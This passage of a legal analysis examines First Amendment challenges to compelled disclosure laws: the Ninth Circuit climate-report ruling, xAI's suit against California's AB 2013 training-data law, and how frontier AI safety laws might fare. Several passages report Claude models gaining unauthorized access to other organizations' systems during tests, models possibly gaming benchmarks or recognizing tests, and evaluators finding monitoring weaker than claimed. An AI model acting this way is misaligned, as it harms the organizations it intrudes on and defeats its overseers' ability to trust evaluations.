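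California has the better argument about the word "ideological". A company can expect a carbon tax without supporting or opposing one, and deciding whether to move a warehouse off a flood plain is an ordinary business judgment. The Chamber is right that these reports are not purely factual. Wright agreed, but he treated that as a reason to deny Zauderer review, not to take the reports out of commercial speech.

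The majority's conclusions about the two laws are also hard to reconcile. It held that emissions figures are commercial speech because investors use them to judge risk, but that a company's own account of that risk is not commercial speech. Yet most investors would care more about the risk than about the amount of gas emitted.

Still, SB 261 differs from securities rules in two ways that help the Chamber. It covers private companies as well as those that raise money from the public. It also singles out one politically divisive subject, whereas a securities filing covers a company's main risks in general. The choice of subject probably explains the result better than the reports' use of forecasts.

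### Regulating emissions instead

Because strict scrutiny concerns the burden on speech rather than on profits, the judges could treat an emissions limit as less restrictive than a required report, even if the limit cost companies more. The same reasoning would defeat almost any disclosure law intended mainly to change companies' conduct, because a state can usually regulate that conduct directly. A law intended to inform people is easier to defend, because investors can't learn about a company's finances from an emissions limit.

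The suggestion is also less practical than it sounds, because the laws cover national companies and California can't limit emissions from a factory in Ohio.

If the state did set limits, it could argue that requiring the reports needed to enforce them is part of regulating conduct. King & Spalding notes that Nguyen asked at the argument whether California was defending the laws on that basis, since it already regulates emissions. Wright had rejected a similar argument because he thought the laws' main purpose and effect was to compel speech. Even if the argument justified requiring emissions measurements, it would do little to justify SB 261, because officials don't need a company's forecast of its own finances to enforce an emissions limit.

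### The partial dissent and the open questions

Stempel reports that Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked both laws, so California won on Scope 1 and 2 reports by two votes to one. That ruling is less secure than the one against California on climate-risk reports, which was unanimous.

The case now returns to Wright, who must decide whether the rest of SB 253 is severable from the Scope 3 requirement. California can argue that the law can operate without Scope 3 reporting, because the first reports, due the day after the ruling, did not have to include those emissions.

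Either side could ask a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal. WilmerHale put the deadline at around November 23. *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (The Dispute Index, 2026), updated that day, listed no such request. The Chamber has said it will seek permanent injunctions. Wright had scheduled a trial for October 2026 but paused the case during the appeal.

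### The rule for other fields

Under the ruling, a state can probably make a company report measurements of its own operations that bear on a commercial transaction, but it probably can't make the company predict or evaluate a danger on a politically contested subject if a less restrictive law would work. Courts could apply this rule elsewhere.

Under this rule, a state could probably make a gun manufacturer report how many defective guns it had recalled, but not how gun violence should change its business plans. A bank's estimate of what it would lose in a recession is harder to classify. The judges objected to SB 261 because its reports involved both prediction and political controversy, and the bank's estimate involves only prediction.

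## xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires companies to publish summaries of the data used to build their AI systems. xAI, which belongs to SpaceX and makes the chatbot Grok, wants federal courts to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026, nine days after it ruled on climate reports in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. If a state can't require the mostly factual disclosures in AB 2013, it would struggle to require much else from an AI developer.

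### What AB 2013 requires

California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) applies to generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images and video. Unlike SB 53, it has no threshold for revenue or computing power. It covers any person, company or government agency that builds or substantially modifies such a system for the public, whether or not users pay. Developers had to post the information on their websites by January 1, 2026, for systems released since the start of 2022. They must also post it before releasing each new system or substantial update.

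The developer must give a "high-level summary" of the datasets it used, including for testing and fine-tuning. The summary must cover at least twelve topics:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose.
3. The number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate.
4. The types of data points, such as the kinds of labels attached to them.
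5. Whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them.
7. Whether they include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate information about consumers.
9. Whether the developer cleaned or otherwise changed the data, and why.
10. When the data was collected, and whether collection is continuing.
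11. When the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data.

The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft in the national airspace. It also exempts defense and national-security systems that only federal bodies can use.

Developers don't have to release the datasets or list individual works. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wonders whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. She might learn where a dataset came from and when the company collected it, but probably couldn't confirm that it included her drawing.

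AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects the attorney general to enforce it through California's unfair competition law. The statute doesn't specify how detailed a training-data summary must be. OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted summaries by January 2026, and Sokhansanj found them general, especially OpenAI's.

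### What xAI claims

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, in the federal trial court for the Central District of California. (Sokhansanj and Arnold's article wrongly places the filing in the Northern District.) In January it asked for a preliminary injunction. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026) quotes its description of AB 2013 as "a content- and viewpoint-based requirement that triggers and fails strict scrutiny".

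xAI gave two reasons for strict scrutiny besides the general rule about compelled speech. It argued that the exemptions favor some kinds of AI over others, and that California wanted to expose "biased" training data and so influence what models say. Sokhansanj thinks the argument about exemptions is weak, because an exemption for defense systems doesn't favor any message. The argument about bias draws on *NIFLA*, since a dispute about political bias could make the disclosures controversial, but none of the twelve topics mentions bias.

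xAI also wanted to keep California from using the more lenient tests. It argued that Zauderer review should cover only disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or at most speech that proposes a sale. It added that consumers would get little value from the information.

xAI claims that forcing it to publish trade secrets violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its property without compensation. It also claims that the law is unconstitutionally vague because a developer can't determine from terms such as "high-level summary" and "data point" how much to publish.

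### Judge Bernal's reasoning

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. He first found that xAI could sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that on the speech claim, he started from Ninth Circuit precedent that a law requiring someone to tell the public something specific faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial.

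Bernal thought the training-data summary was probably commercial speech. It doesn't propose a sale, but the Ninth Circuit had already accepted that compelled statements can be commercial speech if they inform people about actual or potential transactions. Someone choosing a model might want to know whether it was trained on medical data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, which reproduces much of the order, shows that he also rejected the argument about bias. xAI had quoted a complaint about biased data from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill. Bernal accepted that some customers might choose a model for its perceived politics, but he found nothing in the statute that would let California censor models because of their training data.

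The judge then had to choose between *Zauderer* review and intermediate scrutiny. He said he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy most of the *Zauderer* test. But the Supreme Court had rarely applied that test outside misleading advertising, and AB 2013 was even further from that setting. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson*.

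The least convincing step in the ruling is skipping the question of whether *Zauderer* review covers disclosures unrelated to deception. The Ninth Circuit held that it does when it upheld Berkeley's cellphone warning in 2019, and trial judges in California have to follow that decision. Skipping the question, as the judges did in *Sanchez*, makes sense only if the law passes the harder test, and Bernal didn't find that AB 2013 does.

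Bernal found only that xAI had not yet shown that the law fails. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data. But evidence might later show that the summaries are of little use for important decisions, or that California demanded more than it needed. The state would also have to show an interest beyond satisfying consumers' curiosity. Bernal concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which falls short of the likelihood of success required for a preliminary injunction.

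The other two claims also failed at this stage. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the takings claim was too abstract. On vagueness, Bernal noted that a detailed list follows the words "high-level summary", and that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

### Why the state's supporters worried

The first ruling favored California, but the test the court applied could still defeat the law. It allows a judge to ask whether legislators required more disclosure than they needed, so xAI's lawyers could challenge the twelve topics one at a time. A hospital has an obvious reason to ask what kinds of data a model was trained on, as does a publisher to ask about copyright. It is harder to say how a customer would use the date a developer first used a dataset. Under Zauderer review, that topic would probably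 survive with the others.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing and could hold up new laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that supports AB 2013, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". Delay matters more in AI than in most industries because if a lawsuit holds up a training-data summary for two years, the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone reads it.

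### The arguments on appeal

xAI's opening brief in May called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The company had already set out its theory at length in the Oregon drug-price case. In that filing, *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (Murphy, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), its lawyers argue that commercial speech "does no more than propose a commercial transaction", so a company that is saying nothing can't be engaged in it. They think intermediate scrutiny applies only to restrictions on what companies choose to say, and Zauderer review only to corrections of misleading advertisements. A duty to publish training data would then face strict scrutiny.

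Murphy and colleagues are most persuasive when they accuse the Ninth Circuit of circular reasoning. In the Oregon case, the court cited the reports' usefulness to buyers as a reason to apply an easier test, and then again as a reason the state passed it. The lawyers warn that a state could make Rolex explain its prices or make Goldman Sachs publish the hours that junior bankers work. Requiring evidence that buyers need the information can limit such demands, but only if judges take the requirement seriously.

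xAI's definition of commercial speech is less persuasive. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, replied in a brief supporting California that the Supreme Court wrote only that commercial speech is "usually defined" that way. The coalition also pointed out that sellers rarely want to make the disclosures that states require. Tobacco companies have no economic reason to publicize the dangers of smoking, for instance. If a seller's reluctance made a statement noncommercial, most product warnings would face strict scrutiny.

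The two sides also disagree about how AB 2013 compares with earlier laws:

- **Oregon's drug-price reports.** xAI says these went to a state agency, whereas AB 2013 makes companies address the public directly. The difference is small, since Oregon generally publishes the reports.
- **California's social media reports.** xAI compares AB 2013 to the law that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *X Corp.*, and objects in particular to the topics that mention an "intended purpose". LASST answers that developers don't have to take a position on a political dispute. Explaining why a company removed duplicate records is indeed very different from explaining what it considers hate speech.
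- **Food labels.** At a hearing in February, xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when they argued about trade secrets. The comparison helps California. A can of Coca-Cola lists its ingredients without giving away the formula, and AB 2013 lets developers describe the amount of data in broad ranges.

California told the appeals court that the disclosures are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Transformer reports that the state, like LASST, wants the judges to apply the most lenient test. LASST says businesses need the information to avoid liability, for example if a model was trained on copyrighted work or private medical records. Financial advisers may need it to meet their duties to clients.

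LASST also defends the law as a way to protect children, because researchers have found images of child sexual abuse in several prominent training datasets. That argument is weaker, since AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose whether a dataset contains such images. At most, naming a dataset would help outsiders check it.

LASST's brief also complicates Bernal's answer about bias. It quotes a California Senate analysis, according to which transparency about training data "helps identify and mitigate biases", so the idea did not come only from a labor group. LASST argues that bias here is a technical fault. A traffic model trained only on weekday commutes, for example, will be wrong on weekends. That is a good reason to want the information, but xAI can reply that people also use "bias" to mean political slant.

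The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which defends free speech, also sided with California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) says that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, and that AB 2013 doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. The institute's support makes it harder to present the case as a contest between free speech and regulation.

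A group of AI researchers told the court that outsiders can't reliably find problems in training data by studying a model's outputs alone, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). If they are right, California can't replace the disclosures with its own estimates, though the Ninth Circuit thought it could do so for emissions in companies' supply chains.

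xAI may also have trouble showing that it needs an injunction. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of LASST's brief by one of the groups that joined it, says that xAI has already complied with AB 2013 without apparent harm to its business.

### What the Ninth Circuit could decide

As of November 28, 2026, Popular AI reported, the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision. It could rule in several ways:

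| Ruling | Effect on AB 2013 | Effect on other disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| **For California, under Zauderer review** | Stays in force, and xAI's speech claim becomes very hard to win | States can require facts about a company's own product without much evidence |
| **For California, under intermediate scrutiny** | Stays in force while xAI gathers evidence | States must be ready to justify each duty |
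| **For California, because xAI has shown too little so far** | Stays in force | Little guidance |
| **For xAI, under strict scrutiny** | California can't enforce it against xAI for now | Most public disclosure duties become vulnerable, including those outside AI |
| **For xAI, on takings or vagueness** | California can't enforce it against xAI for now | Less danger to laws with clear terms and exceptions for trade secrets |

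A ruling for California under intermediate scrutiny looks most likely after *Sanchez*. If a company's own emissions figures are commercial speech because they matter to investors, facts about an AI product that matter to its buyers should qualify too. xAI's best response may be that a developer can't always know who owns material it copied from the internet, just as a manufacturer can't measure its suppliers' emissions. But that objection applies to only a few of the required disclosures, and the developer at least has the data.

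Rashkovich also expects California to win. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group supporting the state, told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low", but that a loss for California would close off an approach to regulation. A broad ruling for xAI would endanger SB 53. It would not bind courts in New York or Illinois, which are outside the Ninth Circuit, but companies there would cite it.

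Bernal relied on the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Oregon case, so the Supreme Court could undermine his decision if it takes up that case. LASST argues that AB 2013 would still be safe under older Ninth Circuit decisions on cellphones and sugary drinks. That would be true if the justices faulted only Oregon's requirement to explain prices, but if they adopted xAI's definition of commercial speech, the older decisions would be vulnerable too.

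### Colorado and the federal government

xAI filed a second suit on April 9, 2026, this time against Colorado. The state's SB 24-205 requires reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes xAI's complaint that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".

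xAI's Colorado claim differs from its California claim because it concerns what a model tells its users, not what a company reports about the model. It is closer to the dispute over wedding websites in *303 Creative* than to a challenge to an ingredients label. A win in Colorado would therefore do little to settle whether California can require training-data summaries.

The Justice Department moved to join the Colorado case on xAI's side, but on different grounds. It argued that the law violates equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. No judge ruled on either argument at that stage. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the parties jointly asked for a pause because Colorado's legislators might replace the law, and that a magistrate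 judge agreed. HR Dive reports that xAI would have 28 days after any new law or implementing rule to renew its challenge.

The Justice Department intervened in the Colorado case after President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* notes that the order established an AI Litigation Task Force. The order also singles out state laws that may require AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which is what xAI says AB 2013 does. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the Colorado case as apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The government relied on equal protection in that case instead of free speech. An executive order can't invalidate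 a state law by itself, so the administration would still have to persuade a court or Congress to do so.

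## Which frontier AI safety disclosures are exposed

xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013 concerns training data, and most of what that law requires is factual. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also make developers write about how dangerous their own models are. No court appears to have ruled on any of these three safety laws, so any view of how they would fare is analysis, not settled law.

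Which disclosures are exposed depends largely on the rule the courts adopt. They could review every business disclosure leniently, asking only whether a duty is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. That would go further than *Zauderer*, which still excludes opinions. They could follow the Ninth Circuit's approach in *Sanchez* and apply intermediate scrutiny to facts about a company's own operations and strict scrutiny to forecasts. Or they could apply strict scrutiny to everything, which is roughly what xAI wants.

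| Duty | Lenient review for all | Intermediate for a company's own facts, strict for forecasts | Strict review for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages and similar facts | Safe | Safe | Probably fails |
| Ownership and contact details (New York and Illinois) | Safe | Safe | Uncertain |
| Published safety framework | Safe | Probably safe | Probably fails |
| Reasons for changing the framework | Safe | Probably safe | Probably fails |
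| Critical incident reports | Safe | Probably safe | Uncertain |
| Published audit findings (Illinois) | Probably safe | Probably safe | Probably fails |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Safe | Uncertain | Probably fails |
| Published summaries of risk assessments | Probably safe | Uncertain | Probably fails |

### Facts, policies and explanations

Release dates and supported languages are easy to defend under the first two rules, because they describe the developer's own product and anyone can check them. Registration is only slightly more intrusive. Gluck notes that New York wants the names of everyone who has held at least 5% of a privately held developer in the past five years. But owning shares is not like donating to a cause, so a developer gets little help from the Supreme Court's rulings on donor lists.

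Under strict scrutiny, the duties to disclose plain facts could be among the first that courts strike down, even though they are the most harmless. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but telling the public which languages a chatbot supports is not. The duty to disclose ownership is more likely to survive because developers file those details with a state office, and a court might accept that as ordinary government business.

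Shortly before Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the law firm Akerman argued that published frameworks, audit results and incident reports describe "internal processes and external events, not ideological positions". It contrasted them with the reports in *X Corp.*, in which platforms had to reveal their views on hate speech. It also pointed out that hardly anyone disputes that an AI company should have a policy for preventing catastrophes.

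That argument holds for most of the framework, such as the description of how a company protects its model weights. It is less convincing for the thresholds, because the company has to explain what level of capability it considers dangerous. The requirement to publish the whole framework would probably still pass intermediate scrutiny, because publishing it supports the duty to follow it.

The state would also need evidence of a real danger, and it has more now than when California passed SB 53. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe as the laws define it, but they make loss of control harder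 to dismiss as hypothetical.

The largest developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, which would count against the state under strict scrutiny. A court could ask, as the judges did in *Sanchez*, why incentives wouldn't be enough.

The duty to justify framework changes is fairly safe under the split rule because of the Fifth Circuit's ruling on share buybacks, unless the Supreme Court takes the Oregon drug-price case and rules that a state can't make companies explain themselves. The duty looks weak under strict scrutiny because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks on their own.

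### Incidents, audits and internal use

Incident reporting is the easiest of the important duties to defend because each report describes an event, only officials see it, and most of its content is factual.

These reports might survive even strict scrutiny. The laws define critical incidents narrowly, and officials can't learn about an accident in a company's laboratory unless someone tells them. A court could also treat the reports like tax returns and exempt them from strict scrutiny. xAI left this possibility open when it distinguished AB 2013 from Oregon's law on the ground that Oregon's reports go to a state agency.

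A speech claim against Illinois's audit requirement would have to focus on the duty to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings, because hiring an auditor and opening the files is conduct. Public companies already publish their auditors' opinions, which suggests that this duty would pass intermediate scrutiny. But AI auditors lack the shared standards that accountants have, which weakens the comparison. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that Illinois would have private auditors make "highly subjective determinations". Still, checking whether a company followed its written framework is less subjective than judging whether its model is safe.

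Even under lenient review, a developer could argue that the audit is unduly burdensome. The Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that the state had no standards or qualified evaluators in place. The burden argument will be strong if nobody can do the audits by 2028, but the bill's House sponsor expects the large accounting firms to enter the market, which would weaken it. Strict scrutiny would probably defeat the publication duty even if auditors are available. Developers must also send the report to the attorney general and the emergency agency, so Illinois could publish it itself.

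Developers' summaries of the risk from using models inside the company are confidential, and they contain judgments. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on hedge-fund filings favors the state because the summaries, like those filings, are read only by an agency. *NetChoice* favors the developer because confidentiality didn't protect a requirement that companies report their opinions about harm. Under the split rule, the result could go either way. Under strict scrutiny, a developer could argue that officials should request the underlying test results and draw their own conclusions.

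### Is an AI risk summary like a climate-risk report?

The duty to publish a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is the hardest to classify. Under the lenient rule it probably survives, though a court that kept *Zauderer*'s requirement that disclosures be factual might not uphold it. Under strict scrutiny it probably fails, since the state could collect the evidence and publish its own view. Under the split rule the outcome depends on whether the summary is a forecast. California would argue that it describes what the company already does. A challenger would argue that it is the same kind of disclosure as SB 261's, applied to a different danger, and would cite the Ninth Circuit's phrase "a speculative and contested policy question", which WilmerHale quotes.

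California has the better argument about vocabulary, because SB 261 made companies follow a task force's recommendations, while an AI developer picks its own tests and terms. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its discussion of misalignment, meaning models with aims their developer did not intend, on eight numbered claims whose content and wording no legislature chose. One is that expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely".

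California wrote the definition of catastrophic risk, and a developer has to report on the dangers in that definition even if it worries more about others. Anthropic now has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its own safety policy. The blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the compliance document is weaker and has no binding rules on internal use. A challenger could cite the compliance document as proof that the state makes companies write things they otherwise wouldn't. California could reply that it is hardly dictating what a company says if the company can write its own weaker version.

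Climate-risk reports also differ from AI risk assessments because they cover what floods, customers and legislators might do to a company, while AI risk assessments cover what a company's product might do to other people, the usual subject of a safety warning. Still, part of an AI risk assessment resembles the Scope 3 emissions that the Ninth Circuit found too remote from the reporting company, because whether a model helps someone make a virus depends on who tries and what they already know. A judge could treat the test results as facts about the developer's own product and the predictions about users as speculation about other people's behavior.

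Tests give the state only limited help. Developers can measure how well a model answers virology questions, but the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She adds that training may have taught models to game the published benchmarks.

Experts can also disagree after reading the same evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of Anthropic's report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Climate reporting was more standardized, since most companies in one survey already used the framework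 in SB 261, but California still lost.

Whether a risk disclosure counts as controversial may depend more on politics than on method. Akerman records that SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, so AI catastrophe isn't yet a partisan subject in the way climate change is. But people disagree about how likely it is, and Cotra notes that a number of researchers and industry leaders now want to slow AI development because of it. A published risk assessment bears directly on that debate. Sokhansanj and Arnold also point out that courts have treated a scientific dispute as enough to make a disclosure controversial, so a challenger wouldn't have to show a partisan one.

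On balance, the summary SB 53 requires is slightly closer to a report on existing practice than to the disclosure SB 261 requires, because it covers what a company's own assessments found rather than how a public controversy should change its business. California assumes in its argument that the assessments would exist anyway, but SB 53 also requires a framework describing how the company assesses catastrophic risk. The state therefore helps create the opinion it then makes the company publish, and a judge could treat the two requirements as a single compelled forecast.

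### Who would sue

xAI has sued over AB 2013 and over Colorado's anti-discrimination law, but apparently neither it nor anyone else had challenged the three safety laws by early December 2026. It is still the most likely plaintiff among the developers, because its theory of commercial speech would defeat most of their public disclosure duties. The Colorado suit may also have encouraged it. The state repealed that law before it took effect and passed a narrower one, though Akerman thinks political pressure might have produced the same result without a lawsuit.

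The other possible plaintiffs are trade groups. TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google and Amazon, all objected to SB 315. To sue, a trade group generally needs at least one member that the law affects, and Akerman estimates that SB 315 covers perhaps a dozen companies. In the climate case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had thousands of covered companies to draw on, yet only U-Haul gave evidence for the injunction. An AI trade group would have far fewer possible witnesses, and some of them support the laws.

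OpenAI and Anthropic both backed Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that the company's policy work now centers on passing similar laws in several states. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said the Illinois law would help "establish a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". In the reply reproduced by Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version.

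Frontier developers also have business reasons not to sue. They already publish most of what the laws require, and the maximum fines are small next to their revenue. A developer that sued would look to customers as if it wanted to keep quiet about catastrophic risk. It might also have to hand over internal safety records, which would be worse for it than publishing a summary it wrote itself.

However, support for these laws has limits. Mowshowitz discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would override significant parts of state law. He thought the draft had some good provisions but was not clearly better than passing nothing. A company can therefore support disclosure and still want the state requirements removed, and a federal statute would remove them without anyone having to win a First Amendment case.

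A developer could also raise the speech question as a defense to enforcement. If an attorney general sought a penalty for an inadequate risk summary, the developer could argue that the state had no power to compel the summary. A company that would never challenge SB 53 in public might well make this argument when facing a fine. The court would then have a specific document to consider and wouldn't need to rule on the whole law.

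### What companies reveal without being compelled

Anthropic's August report goes far beyond the summary that SB 53 requires. Its discussion of misalignment runs to more than 60 pages and includes a section on ways the company might be wrong, for example if models recognize tests more often than the company believes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists several awkward admissions, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. He credits the company with revealing much that it didn't have to, but a reader can't tell what it left out without saying so.

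Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's internal version that October as outside reviewers for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They didn't think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

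Anthropic's published conclusion held up, but the public version made the monitoring behind it look better than it was. Under SB 53, a developer can publish much less than Anthropic did. It can summarize a conclusion of low risk without explaining that the conclusion depends on limited capabilities, as long as the summary isn't materially misleading. That dependence matters because capabilities are improving quickly.

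The terms of outside review have changed since then. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it did neither. On October 15 it announced that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its findings. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

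Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could "accelerate other AI developers". The October review had no redactions, but it relied on a single document. Evaluators who see more confidential information have more that they can't publish. METR could at least disclose that redactions had occurred and describe the important ones in general terms, so readers know roughly what is missing.

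In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before the October announcement, argues that such arrangements can't restrain a company. Gyges points out that METR has too few staff, that some have close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's powers whenever it liked. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline the audit. The criticism of METR's independence seems too harsh given METR's willingness to disagree in public, but Gyges is right that Anthropic could withdraw those powers. Illinois's auditors, by contrast, will have legal rights to the records, and a company that shuts them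 out can face a penalty.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company gives evaluators information that it won't publish. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Yet computing power is among the easiest things for a state to make a developer disclose. A state would find it much harder to compel opinions about catastrophe, which Anthropic already volunteers.

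### What the public would lose

If courts adopted the split rule and struck down only the risk summaries, the immediate loss would be modest, because the framework and incident duties would remain and Anthropic would probably keep publishing its reports. The loss would be greater at companies that volunteer less. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside their companies.

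Applying strict scrutiny to every disclosure requirement would do much more damage, because a developer has to follow a framework only if it has one. If a state couldn't require a framework, a developer could avoid the penalty for breaking its promises by making none. It could also revise a voluntary policy without explaining why. Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. SB 53 lets a company make such changes to its framework but requires it to justify them publicly.

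The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would probably survive even then, since the First Amendment gives little protection to statements that deceive customers. But if only that ban survived, cautious lawyers would have a reason to recommend publishing less.

Incident reporting has a different weakness, which no court ruling would fix. A legal deadline that runs from discovery has no effect on incidents nobody has looked for. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three. In August, while gathering records for METR, the company noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and it later found a fourth break-in, from January. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts. The break-ins probably weren't critical safety incidents under SB 53, because most categories require death or injury and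 Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The public learned about them because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

### What lawmakers might do instead

Chen warned that states that lose disclosure laws may turn to direct rules, and the judges in *Sanchez* suggested that California regulate emissions instead of requiring disclosure.

Audits are the most likely substitute for public disclosure because Illinois has already passed a law requiring them. A state could drop the duty to publish and have auditors report only to officials. That would avoid most of the speech problem but leave the public relying on whatever the officials chose to release. Inspections could still raise a claim like the one in *Washington Post v. McManus*.

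New York already makes large developers register, and legislators could go further with a licensing law that requires them to prove a model is safe before releasing it. A developer could answer that models produce text, and that the First Amendment protects especially strongly against having to get permission before publishing. The state would cite *TikTok*, where the justices upheld a severe restriction because the government's concern had nothing to do with what users posted. That precedent is a good fit for a rule about securing model weights but a weaker one for a ban on models that explain how to make weapons, because the danger there lies in what the model tells people.

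Developers could also argue that state limits interfere with interstate commerce. Akerman doubts this would defeat SB 315, since the law treats Illinois companies no better than others and the Supreme Court has urged "extreme caution" before striking down such laws. A ban on releasing a model would be more vulnerable than a reporting requirement, because a company that sells one model nationwide might have to withhold it everywhere. Congress could also override state limits. Calvin thinks language in Anthropic's draft bill was meant to stop states from blocking dangerous releases. Illinois prepared for a federal law by letting its emergency agency accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, including independent audits, in place of the state's own.

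Perhaps the greatest difficulty with a direct rule is the practical one of setting a standard, such as how much help with a virus is too much. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while the evidence is hidden inside companies. Legislators passed the disclosure laws partly to get that evidence. If they lose access to it, they may end up with a crude rule or, as after the veto of SB 1047, no rule for a while.

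If courts struck down only the required risk summaries, a legislature could still require test results and have officials publish the conclusions. But the state would need people who can interpret the tests, and it would be competing for them with the companies whose models they would assess.

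## Whether the EU AI Act can supply what American law cannot compel

The First Amendment binds American governments but not European ones. The largest American developers sell their models in Europe, where the European Union's AI Act requires them to disclose a good deal about those models. Americans can read whatever the companies publish to comply. European law might therefore make the information available even if American courts strike down a duty to disclose it.

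The legal part of this argument is sound. An American judge can't strike down a European regulation, so a company that dislikes one has to obey it, fight it in European courts or leave the European market. But the argument works only for information the public can see, and most of what the AI Act requires developers to disclose about danger goes to regulators in confidence.

### What the Act requires

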